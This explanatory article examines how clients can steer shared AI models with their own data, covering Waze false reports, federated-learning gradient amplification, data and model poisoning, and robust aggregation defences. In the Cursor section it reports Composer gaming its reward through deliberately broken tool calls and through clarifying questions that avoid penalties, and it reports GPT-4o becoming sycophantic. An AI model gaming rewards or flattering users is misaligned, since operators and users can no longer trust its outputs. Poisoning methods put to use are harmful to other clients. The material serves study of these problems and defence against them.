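# How clients can manipulate a shared AI model through their own data

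## How does one client's data reach everyone else's answers?

Many AI systems learn from their users' data or use it to compute answers. For example, a navigation app estimates traffic from its drivers' phones, and a chatbot company trains its next model partly on its customers' conversations. Such a system is a *shared model*, meaning that its outputs to each client depend on data from many clients. A *client* is a person or firm that both uses the model and supplies data to it. The *operator* is the company or body that runs the model and decides how to use clients' data. A client can therefore change the answers other clients receive by choosing what data to submit.

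Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, is an everyday example. Its drivers report accidents, speed traps and closed roads, and the app uses these reports to route other drivers. When roadworks closed a route near Timothy Connor's home in Takoma Park, Maryland, Waze and similar apps sent several hundred extra cars an hour down his quiet street instead of along the marked detour (Lake Tahoe News, 2016). Every rush hour for two weeks, Connor posted a false report of a wreck or other blockage on his street, until Waze removed him.

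Connor used an ordinary account and the same report button as every other driver, without breaking into anything. *Strategic input* is data that a client is entitled to submit but chooses for its effect on the shared model. Connor's reports were strategic input, and they were also *misreporting*, meaning that they differed from what he knew to be true. But strategic input can be truthful, as when a resident tries to influence traffic by reporting every real hazard on his own street and none on the next one.

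Client data reach other clients' answers by four main routes, which differ considerably in how soon the effect appears and how long it lasts.

### Periodic retraining

The slowest route is through the next version of the model. The operator collects client data for weeks or months, trains a new version on that data along with much other material, tests it and releases it. Between releases, clients can't change the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this as normal for large language models, which don't learn while users are talking to them.

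GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, trains AI models on data from individual subscribers to its coding assistant Copilot unless they opt out. This policy took effect on 24 April 2026, as The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reported. The data include what users type, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub leaves out customers on its business plans but expects the training to improve the models for all users, so a firm on such a plan may be affected by other people's data without contributing any. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were also trained partly on data from OpenAI's users, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

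The delay depends on the release schedule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every two or three months. An operator can delete a stored document, but as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once it is in the weights. The pattern may also carry over to the next version of the model if the operator builds that version from the old one or trains it on the same data.

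### Feedback from live use

*Feedback training* updates a model based on how users rate or react to its outputs. Developers can apply this feedback in the next big release or sooner. The best-documented example of fast updates comes from Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor. SpaceX bought Cursor in a deal that took effect in August 2026, according to Verdict.

Cursor first built the loop for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how those key presses become training data. The "RL" of the title is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards whatever earned more. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and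 showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. Training on this reward therefore pushes Tab to show a suggestion when users would take it more than a quarter of the time, and otherwise to stay silent. The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.

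The training step is a *gradient update*. The gradient gives, for each weight in the model, how much the average reward would change if that weight rose slightly. The update moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the reward, so that well-rewarded suggestions become more likely and badly rewarded ones less so. With Cursor's method, the calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. After every step, Cursor therefore has to release the changed model and collect users' reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab supplies this data by handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

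The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many clients it would take to suppress a suggestion for everyone. A type of suggestion that users accept 30 percent of the time earns 0.05 on average, so Tab shows it. If a share s of the people who see it reject it every time, acceptance falls to 0.3(1 − s). Once s passes one sixth, acceptance drops below 25 percent, and training pushes the model to stop showing that suggestion to anyone. One sixth of the audience is a very large number of people for a common line of code, but it might be only a handful for an obscure programming library. This is only arithmetic on the simplified reward, and Cursor describes no users who have tried it.

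*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the description to March 2026. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these interactions, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions, using its own benchmark CursorBench among other tests, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times in a day. The signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress. Large batches also dilute each client's contribution.

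Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These are Cursor's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error, and the company has since replaced the model, most recently with Composer 2.5 (*Introducing Composer 2.5*). The first two measures are also user reactions, the same sort of evidence that the loop trains on, so clients who reacted strategically would distort both the training and the test of it. Only the separate benchmark stage might reveal the distortion.

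Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which the model, not a user, gamed the reward. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could bring no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. In the subtler case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

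Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That seems right as long as users are reacting to the output in front of them. A client who reacts in order to influence the next version of the model breaks that assumption, and neither of Cursor's two fixes was meant for that.

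Pooled user feedback can also change a model for everyone without anyone intending it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings were one suspected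 cause among several.

Nobody in this case was trying to manipulate the model. People gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked, and those ratings helped change the answers that everyone received. The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in its A/B tests, which rely partly on the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The effect was short-lived because it was obvious and OpenAI still had the old version. A subtler shift could have stayed in place until a later update undid it.

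### How common fast loops are

Cursor's pace was still unusual in 2026. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described leading deployed models as fixed between updates. Providers have a safety reason to be cautious. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training.

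However, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on systems that keep learning after release. Most systems released so far rely on memory or on agents that revise their own written instructions, because a company can inspect and reverse such changes. Regularly updating a model's weights remains harder. Trajectory, one of the startups attempting it, trains other companies' models on their users' behaviour. MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* reported that Trajectory did so weekly and was aiming for hourly updates. *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era*, from Trajectory's infrastructure supplier Baseten, describes a pipeline that takes a newly trained version to live users in roughly an hour and tests it there against the old one. There is less evidence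 that any large general chatbot is updated this way. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a secondary account, describes weekly updates to xAI's Grok based on real-world use, but weekly releases alone would not show that users' data had changed the weights.

Trajectory has a separate model for each customer company, so one company's users can't affect another's through these models. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Separating models limits how far a client's influence can spread, but it also means fewer clients share each model, so each client has more influence over it.

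### Data pooled at the moment of the answer

A false report to Waze takes effect within minutes, without retraining, because the app uses current reports when it computes a route. The effect should end when the report expires or other drivers contradict it. One firm's data can also affect other firms' results without retraining in pricing software that uses competitors' figures.

Waze's officials emphasize that other drivers will contradict a false report. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016), they say that the system can tell when a user isn't moving, and that when someone invents an accident, the next ten drivers to pass the spot will report the road clear. Connor still lasted two weeks filing false reports. Even if each one was corrected quickly, he filed a new one every rush hour, and a false report that works sends away the drivers who would have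 disproved it.

How far one client's report can move the answer depends on the *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines many clients' contributions into one number or one model. The two simplest rules are the mean and the median. Suppose five drivers on a road report speeds of 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48 km/h. The mean (the sum divided by five) and the median (the middle value when the reports are sorted) are both 44. If the fastest driver reports 4 instead of 48, the mean falls to 35.2 but the median falls only to 42. Changing one of n reports by some amount changes the mean by that amount divided by n, so a client who can report any number can move the mean to any value. He can move the median no further than a neighbouring report, whatever number he submits.

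In *federated learning*, clients such as phones or hospitals jointly train a model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to the clients, and each client computes an update from its own data and sends it back. The server combines the updates, usually by a mean that gives more weight to clients with more data, applies the result to the model and starts another round. With 100 equally weighted clients, each normally contributes a hundredth of the combined update. But a client that multiplies its update by 100 can contribute about as much as all the others together, unless the server limits the size of updates or replaces the mean with something like a median. The resulting change stays in the model until later rounds undo it.

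### A memory that serves several users

The newest route is through notes that an AI agent saves and later consults when working for other people. GitHub (2026) released a memory feature of this kind for Copilot in public preview in January 2026. When a developer works with Copilot, it may store facts about the repository (the project's shared store of code), such as a coding convention or the command that builds the program. For example, GitHub's documentation describes an agent discovering how a project handles database connections. Copilot's code-review feature can later use that fact to criticise a different developer's work.

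A stored fact is available to others immediately, without any training. It expires after 28 days without use, but the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses it, so a useful fact could last indefinitely. Visual Studio Code's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that when an administrator deletes a fact, it is gone for everyone who uses memory in that repository. This is far easier than removing a pattern from a model's weights.

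GitHub restricts this route fairly tightly. Copilot creates shared facts only from the activity of users with permission to change a repository's code, and uses them only within that repository. It stores each fact with citations to the code that supports it, and checks them against the current code before relying on the fact. That should stop many false facts, but it does less to stop a developer from deliberately getting true facts recorded because they favour his own way of doing things. Deliberate attacks on agents' memories are a larger subject, and belong with the other ways of tampering with language model services.

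### Strategic clients and other troublemakers

Waze has also been manipulated by intruders, people who gain influence through accounts they have no right to. Sophos News (2016) describes Israeli students who, for a school project, wrote a program that impersonated mobile phones, registered thousands of fake Waze users and fed the app false GPS positions until it showed a traffic jam that didn't exist. Connor, by contrast, had one account and used Waze's own report form. Schneier on Security's extract mentions neighbours in the same protest who filed matching false reports so that the reports would seem more credible. They were real users acting as a *collective*, a group that coordinates how its members change their own data, but a dozen of them may look to the operator much like a dozen fake accounts.

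Research on federated learning often assumes a harsher opponent, the *Byzantine client*, which sends the worst possible updates regardless of its own interests. This assumption suits engineers who want a guarantee against everything, including broken machines, but it describes customers poorly. Connor, for example, wanted Waze to work as usual everywhere except on his street. A strategic client generally needs the shared model to stay useful, which limits how much damage he wants to do. It can also make him harder to detect, because he has good reason to keep his data looking normal.

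Some people only want to tune the answers they themselves receive, which is harmless. ChatGPT's custom instructions and Copilot's stored personal preferences are meant for this, and GitHub keeps each user's preferences out of other users' sessions. In recommender systems, which choose videos, songs or products for each user, tuning your own results can also change other people's. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) starts from an idealised recommender that already knows everyone's tastes, so what it shows one person doesn't affect what it shows another. A real recommender has to estimate tastes, using models that generalise across users. Someone who skips every sad song to cheer up her own feed therefore also supplies evidence about what similar listeners want. She is a strategic client only if she skips songs in order to influence what others are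 shown, as people do when they post ratings to push a product up or down.

Byzantine and strategic clients can produce the same skip, rejection or report, so the operator can't tell their motives from the data. But motive determines which remedies could work. Changing the rewards will not deter a Byzantine client, which is assumed to have no interests to appeal to, whereas a strategic client stops misreporting when it no longer benefits from it.

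## Why would a paying client gain by misreporting?

A paying client may gain by misreporting for three main reasons, even though it wants good answers from the shared model and false data generally make a model worse. It may want the model to fit its own circumstances better than everyone else's. It may compete with other clients and gain when their models get worse. Or it may want to change what other people do when they follow the model's advice, as Timothy Connor did when he reported imaginary wrecks on Waze.

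### Moving a mean

Suppose three firms share a forecast that is the mean of the numbers they report. Their true values are 10, 10 and 16, so honest reports give 12, which is 4 too low for the third firm. If that firm reports 28 instead, the mean becomes (10 + 10 + 28)/3 = 16, which matches its true value. The other two firms also get 16, and their error rises from 2 to 6.

The right lie is easy to calculate. If there are n clients, the others' reports add up to S and the client wants the mean to be t, then its report r must satisfy (S + r)/n = t, which gives

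r = nt − S.

In the example this is 3 × 16 − 20 = 28. In a pool of 100 clients where the other 99 report 10 on average, the same firm would have to report 610. The client still has control in a larger pool, but the necessary lie is bigger and easier to notice.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that one client can make any weighted sum equal the result it wants, even when the contributions are long lists of numbers, such as updates to a neural network. The client subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from that result and divides what remains by its own weight. The proof was written with Byzantine clients in mind, but the same algebra works for a selfish one.

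If the operator accepts only numbers from 0 to 20, the third firm can no longer fully control the mean. Its best report is 20, which raises the mean to 13.3. That is still an improvement for the third firm, but the other firms can now respond. If each of them reports 5, the mean falls to 10, which is exactly what they want, and the third firm cannot report a higher number to raise it again. The mean is now 6 away from the third firm's true value, compared with 4 if every firm had been honest.

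This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no client can do better by changing only its own report. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) restates the general result for reports of a single number within limits. If all the clients want different values, then in equilibrium all but at most one report the highest or lowest number allowed. Without limits, the three firms would never reach an equilibrium, because each side could always cancel the other's last report with a more extreme one.

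### Amplified gradients

In federated learning, clients send gradients rather than the values they want. These are gradients of the client's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model fits its data. The temptation to exaggerate comes from *heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between clients' data or goals, so that no single model is best for all. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, illustrate this with a model that is a single number x and four clients with these losses:

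- Client 1: x²
- Client 2: (x − 1)² + 1
- Client 3: 3(x − 2)² + 2
- Client 4: (x − 0.5)² + 3

Client 1 wants x to be 0, while client 3 wants it to be 2. With honest clients, training settles at x = 5/4, where the average loss is lowest. Client 1's true gradient is 2x, but if it sends 6x, as if its loss were 3x², x settles at 15/16, closer to the 0 it wants.

| | Loss if all are honest (x = 5/4) | Loss if client 1 triples its gradient (x = 15/16) |
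|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Client 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Client 3 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| Client 4 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Only client 3 is worse off. Clients 2 and 4 benefit because they also wanted a lower x, so they have no reason to complain. Client 3 already had three times as much influence on x as any other client, because its loss rises three times as steeply. By tripling its gradient, client 1 only gave itself the same influence.

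Client 1 could pull x closer to 0 by multiplying its gradient by a larger factor a. The model then settles at x = 7.5/(a + 5), which never reaches 0 because client 1's true gradient is almost zero near that point, so multiplying it doesn't help much. Amplification is therefore weaker than the freely chosen report in the forecast example, but it is very simple to use because the client doesn't need to know anything about the other clients' data.

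Real data are noisy, and a client that amplifies its data also amplifies the noise in them. Chakarov and colleagues work out when this is worth doing. Each of N clients has its own true value but sees only a noisy sample of it, with variance σ². The server sends everyone the mean of the reported samples. Client 1 has the highest true value, μ₁, and the average of all the true values is μ. If everyone is honest, client 1's expected squared error is

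(μ₁ − μ)² + σ²/N.

The squared gap is there because client 1 differs from the others, and σ²/N is the noise left after averaging. If the others stay honest, client 1 can reduce its error by multiplying its sample by some number above 1 whenever

μ₁(μ₁ − μ) > σ²/N.

A client gains by exaggerating when its difference from the other clients is large compared with the noise in the average. A bigger pool has less noise, so this condition is easier to meet.

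For the firms with values 10, 10 and 16, the best multiplier without noise is 1.75, which turns 16 into 28 as before. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the best multiplier is about 1.65, which cuts the third firm's expected squared error from 21.3 to 8.7. Any multiplier between 1 and about 2.29 gives the firm a lower expected error than honest reporting, so it doesn't have to find the best one exactly.

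Chakarov and colleagues also trained neural networks on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare's text. One client amplified its gradients while the other two reported theirs honestly. The amplifying client gained when there was no penalty, though only marginally on the tweets. For each task, they had merged hundreds or thousands of small datasets into three large clients. The experiments therefore show what a client with about a third of the pool can gain. One phone among thousands might gain a very different amount.

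### When everyone exaggerates

If one client gains by exaggerating, others may do it too. Chakarov and colleagues analyse a version of the averaging game in which every client chooses its own multiplier. The clients' true values vary around a common centre with variance v, and the centre itself varies around zero with variance V. In a very large pool of equally well-informed clients, every client ends up with a multiplier of 1 + v/V.

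Nobody gains an advantage, because all the clients stretch their reports by the same factor and the mean overshoots. Each client's expected squared error is v when everyone is honest and v + v²/V when everyone exaggerates. For example, if V is 100 and v is 25, everyone exaggerates by a quarter and the error rises from 25 to 31.25. All the clients would prefer everyone to be honest, but none of them gains by being honest alone.

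The incentive to misreport disappears when the clients are all alike, because then they all want the same estimate. In smaller pools with poor data, clients may understate their own values so that the mean depends more on other clients' better information.

### Making rivals' models worse

So far the clients have cared only about their own results, but competitors may also care about each other's. The largest technological gains from sharing data come from exchanges between close competitors. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) gives the example of US Steel and ArcelorMittal, which use similar production technologies and inputs. However, a firm can still lose market share if its rivals make better use of the data.

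*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models this trade-off. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer. Precision rises with the amount of data the firm has, and customers favour firms with higher precision. The firm sends a copy of its data to a central pool, so it can still use any data it doesn't declare. Under-reporting therefore hardly affects its own precision but can seriously reduce its rivals'.

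A simple version of their model shows how strong the incentive to misreport can be. Two firms have 100 records each, and the pool gives each firm everything the other declares. Suppose a firm with n records has precision n/(n + 100), the firms split the market in proportion to their precision, and each earns its market share times its precision. If both declare everything, each earns 0.333. If only one hides its records, it earns 0.381 and the honest firm earns 0.214, less than the 0.25 it would earn without sharing. Each firm earns more by hiding, whatever the other does, so both hide everything and earn 0.25.

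Federated learning gives rivals another option, which is to send misleading updates. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study N firms that all want to estimate the same number. Each firm's reward is

(average squared error of its rivals) − λ × (its own squared error),

where λ is a positive number that measures how much it cares about its own accuracy. Each firm then makes two choices:

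- **Attack.** The firm reports its own sample mean plus random noise of size α and, if it likes, a deliberate shift.
- **Defence.** The firm takes the server's average, subtracts its own distortion and mixes the result with its own sample mean. It gives its own data a weight β between 0 (complete trust in the pool) and 1 (none).

A firm knows what noise it added, so it can remove that noise from its own estimate, but its rivals can't. Adding noise therefore harms everyone else without harming the firm, so even a firm that cares far more about its own accuracy than about hurting rivals gains by doing it. The rivals can protect themselves by raising β, but as long as the noise is finite, the pool still contains some useful information and they shouldn't ignore it completely. As long as they give it any weight, the firm gains by adding more noise. The game therefore has no equilibrium with finite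 distortions. The noise grows without limit until the firms might as well have used only their own data.

Misreporting does much less damage if distortions are limited, and Dorner and colleagues think they might be in practice, because firms may be reluctant to send reports that are obviously far from the truth. Take ten firms that would each have an expected squared error of 1 on their own and 0.1 with honest sharing. If every firm adds noise equal to the natural variation in the reports, the error is 0.18, so sharing is still very worthwhile. With three times as much noise the error is 0.53, and with ten times as much, 0.92.

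The result also depends on firms being able to clean up their own copy of the model. A customer of a hosted service usually can't do this and has to use the same damaged model as everyone else. Even in federated learning, it gets harder over many rounds because early noise changes the rest of training. Dorner and colleagues' analysis of training over many rounds lets firms correct only for the noise from the final round. In their neural network experiments, they rewarded saboteurs for damaging the shared model, so they didn't test whether a firm could harm its rivals and still keep a good model. The game also leaves out the risk of being caught and expelled, which could easily outweigh a small gain over rivals.

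### Changing what others do

Connor wanted other drivers to see a false estimate of the traffic on his street. He had no rivals on Waze and didn't need a better estimate himself. Suppose that three people know a street takes 10 minutes to drive, and an app sends traffic elsewhere when their mean report exceeds 15. If one of them lives on the street and reports 26, the mean rises to 15.3 and that person gets a quieter street. All three agree on the true time, so the incentive to misreport doesn't come from heterogeneity in their data.

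Businesses could have the same motive. Colin-Mourre and colleagues distinguish their work on sharing training data from earlier research on competitors who share live market signals. With live signals, a seller might report weak demand in a town to keep other sellers away. The false report needs to work only until the others have decided.

These motives call for different remedies. A separate model for each client would satisfy a client that only wanted a better fit, but not Connor, whose false report had to reach other people's phones. This kind of lie can also do little harm to the liar, because he already knows the truth about the one thing he misreports and can still rely on the system for everything else.

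### Amplify or leave?

A client that dislikes the shared model could stop using it and train its own. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wei and Berry, 2021) compares this option with staying and multiplying one's gradients by a number γ. With γ = 1 the client is honest. As γ grows, the shared model depends more on that client's data, until it is practically the model the client would have trained alone. By choosing γ, the client can therefore get roughly what it would get by leaving, or any model between that and the honest shared one.

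A model trained only on one client's data suits that client but may be unreliable if there isn't much data, while a model trained on everyone's data is more reliable but may suit the client badly. The client's best choice depends on the sizes of these two errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients with plenty of unusual data have the strongest reasons to leave or cheat. However, they compare upper bounds on the errors, and the actual errors may rank differently.

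Another simulation had two clients, with 50 and 400 samples. The small client starts with a ninth of the total weight, and γ = 8 would give it half. When the two clients' data were very similar, the small client's best γ was only slightly above 1. When the data were very different, it did best with an infinitely large γ, which amounts to learning alone. Such a client might as well leave and save the fee. Misreporting is most attractive to a client whose data differ enough that it wants a different model, but which still needs other clients' data to build it.

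### Would real clients do it?

All this assumes that clients know enough to lie well. Blanchard and colleagues let their attacker see everyone else's reports, which a normal client can't. But under a simple mean, a client needs to know only the mean and the number of clients, as long as the others don't change their reports. In the forecast example, the third firm could report 16 honestly, see a mean of 12 and work out that it must add 3 × 4 = 12 to its next report to raise the mean to 16. Federated learning gives clients similar feedback, because the server sends out a new model every round.

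Clients may not know exactly what they want. Zhang and colleagues point out that a client sees only a sample of its data, not the full distribution behind it. A client with little data could easily mistake noise for a real difference and pull the model in the wrong direction.

Laboratory experiments can test whether people notice the incentive to misreport. *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which each student in a group of 21 had an assigned position on a line from 0 to 20. Each student chose a number, and earned more the closer the group's mean came to his or her own position. In the version where students knew how the positions were spread, 44.4 percent of choices were the extreme on the student's own side, and only 8.9 percent were the student's true position. Almost half of the choices were neither,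 so many students were far from perfectly strategic.

The students exaggerated more once they got feedback. In the version where they didn't know how the positions were spread, about 27 percent of choices were extreme before they saw any results. Once they began to see the mean after each round, the share rose from 30 percent in the first two rounds to 51 percent in the last two of that phase. Overall, knowing the other positions made little difference. The students also exaggerated for very small gains. Someone at 15 who chose 20 moved the mean by only about a quarter of a point.

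Puppe and Rollmann asked groups of five to divide a budget among three projects. Under the mean rule, participants usually exaggerated as theory predicts when the best strategy was easy to see, but did so less often when it wasn't. None of the 288 group results under this rule matched what honest reports would have produced, and only eight matched the predicted equilibrium. A neural network has far more dimensions than a three-part budget, so clients are unlikely to find the best lie, but amplifying their gradients may be enough. Firms also have more money at stake than these students, who typically earned about €14, and can hire people to look for a profitable strategy.

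Finally, a client needs enough influence to make misreporting worth the effort. If reports must lie between 0 and 20, one of 21 clients can move the mean by at most 0.95, and one of a million by at most 0.00002. For an individual user of a huge service, a false report usually wouldn't be worth even a minute's work. The incentive is much stronger for a hospital or company in a pool of ten, and for people like Connor who care about a small part of the system where few others report.

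## What can a participant in federated training do, and do robust averages stop it?

A client in federated training can tamper with its data, its labels or the update it sends to the server. Robust alternatives to the mean can stop one extreme update from ruining the model, but moderate misreporting can still influence it. These methods also work worst when honest clients differ a lot from each other, which is when clients have the most reason to misreport.

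### One round of training

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two settings for federated training. In *cross-device* training, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other small devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them for each round. Google trains its Gboard keyboard this way to predict the next word. In *cross-silo* training, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

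In each round, the chosen clients train the current model on their own labelled examples, such as X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "healthy", and send back their updates for the server to combine.

A dishonest hospital could leave out, copy or invent X-rays, or label healthy lungs as diseased. If the server gives more weight to clients with more data, the hospital could overstate how much it has. It could also train honestly and then change the numbers in its update. Researchers call it *data poisoning* when a client tampers with examples or labels to change the model's behaviour, and *model poisoning* when the client alters the update itself.

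Altering the update gives a client more freedom than altering its data, because false data still have to go through the normal training calculation. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), which outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no false data could produce a gradient of 50, but a client that edits its update can write 50. Editing the update on a phone usually means breaking into the app, whereas a hospital or bank may run the training software itself.

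*Untargeted* attacks make the model worse for everyone, while *targeted* attacks change its behaviour only on chosen inputs, such as pictures of striped cars. Shejwalkar and colleagues worry more about untargeted attacks. The operator may never find out that a model with 80 percent accuracy could have reached 85, and a competing service could benefit. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, also consider targeted attacks much weaker because they affect few inputs. But a client that uses the model may prefer a targeted attack, because the model stays good on everything else. A client that only wants a better fit to its own patients needs neither kind of attack, because it can amplify its gradients.

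### Four robust rules

*Robust aggregation* combines contributions so that a minority of extreme ones has limited effect. Suppose five hospitals train a model with only two weights and send these updates:

- A: (1, 2)
- B: (2, 2)
- C: (2, 3)
- D: (3, 3)
- E: (12, −9)

The mean is (4, 0.2). Without hospital E it would be (2, 2.5), so E has doubled the change in the first weight and almost eliminated the change in the second.

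The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median separately for each weight. If xₖ(i) is client i's number for weight k and there are m clients, the result for that weight is

gₖ = median of xₖ(1), …, xₖ(m).

The hospitals' numbers are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 for the first weight and −9, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for the second, so the result is (2, 2).

The *trimmed mean* removes the largest and smallest numbers for each weight and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, write it as

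gₖ = (sum of the remaining numbers) / ((1 − 2β)m),

where β is the fraction removed at each end. With β = 0.2, the server removes one number at each end and gets (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.33 for both weights. The operator has to choose β, and should make it at least as large as the fraction of clients that might be Byzantine.

*Krum* compares whole updates and selects the one closest to its neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues give each update V(i) the score

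s(i) = sum of ‖V(i) − V(j)‖² over the n − f − 2 updates V(j) nearest to it,

where n is the number of clients, f is the number of Byzantine clients the operator wants to tolerate, and ‖V(i) − V(j)‖ is the distance between two updates. The update with the lowest score wins. With five hospitals and f = 1, each score adds up the squared distances to the two nearest updates. The scores are 3 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 446 for E. B and C tie, and Krum takes the one listed first, so the result is B's update, (2, 2).

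Krum ignores distant updates because two colluding clients could otherwise exploit them. One client could send an extreme update that shifts the centre of all the updates, and the other could send exactly that centre. The second client's update would then have the smallest total squared distance to the rest. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of Byzantine clients and n is the total number of clients, so with five clients it covers only one Byzantine client. The guarantee also assumes that honest updates all come from the same distribution and aren't too noisy.

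*Norm clipping* shrinks any update that is too long. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives the formula

clipped update = update / max(1, length/M),

where M is the longest update allowed. The server then takes the mean as usual. E's update has length √(12² + 9²) = 15. With M = 5, the server divides it by 3 to get (4, −3) and leaves the others alone, because they are all shorter than 5. The mean is then (2.4, 1.4).

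Robust aggregation rules can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differed.

| Rule | Result for the five hospitals | Accuracy on CIFAR10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4, 0.2) | 86.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | 84.2 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 2.33) | 86.6 |
| Krum | (2, 2) | 46.9 |
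| Norm clipping | (2.4, 1.4) | 86.6 |

Krum did very badly, probably because it uses only one client's update in each round. Multi-Krum, a version that selects several updates and averages them, reached 86.2 percent.

Clipping takes little compute and is often useful, but it doesn't reliably stop targeted attacks. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), it cut the success rate of one attack on CIFAR10 from 90 to 26 percent without hurting normal accuracy. On Reddit comments, three similar attacks still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time. A lower clipping limit combined with more random noise can stop such attacks, but *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that settings strict enough to do so also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

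### The error that remains

Byzantine clients can still do some damage under any rule, even if all the honest clients have the same kind of data. Suppose that there are m clients with n data points each, and a fraction α of the clients are Byzantine. For problems whose loss has a single lowest point and curves up steadily around it, Yin and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee an error below about

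α/√n + 1/√(nm),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term shrinks as more clients join, but the first doesn't depend on the number of clients.

For example, suppose each client has 100 data points and a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. The formula gives 0.02 with 100 clients and 0.011 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.01 however many clients join. With only n = 100 data points each, honest clients produce estimates that vary by about 1/√n = 0.1. Byzantine clients can hide within this normal variation and all err in the same direction, which shifts the mean by about a tenth of 0.1, or 0.01.

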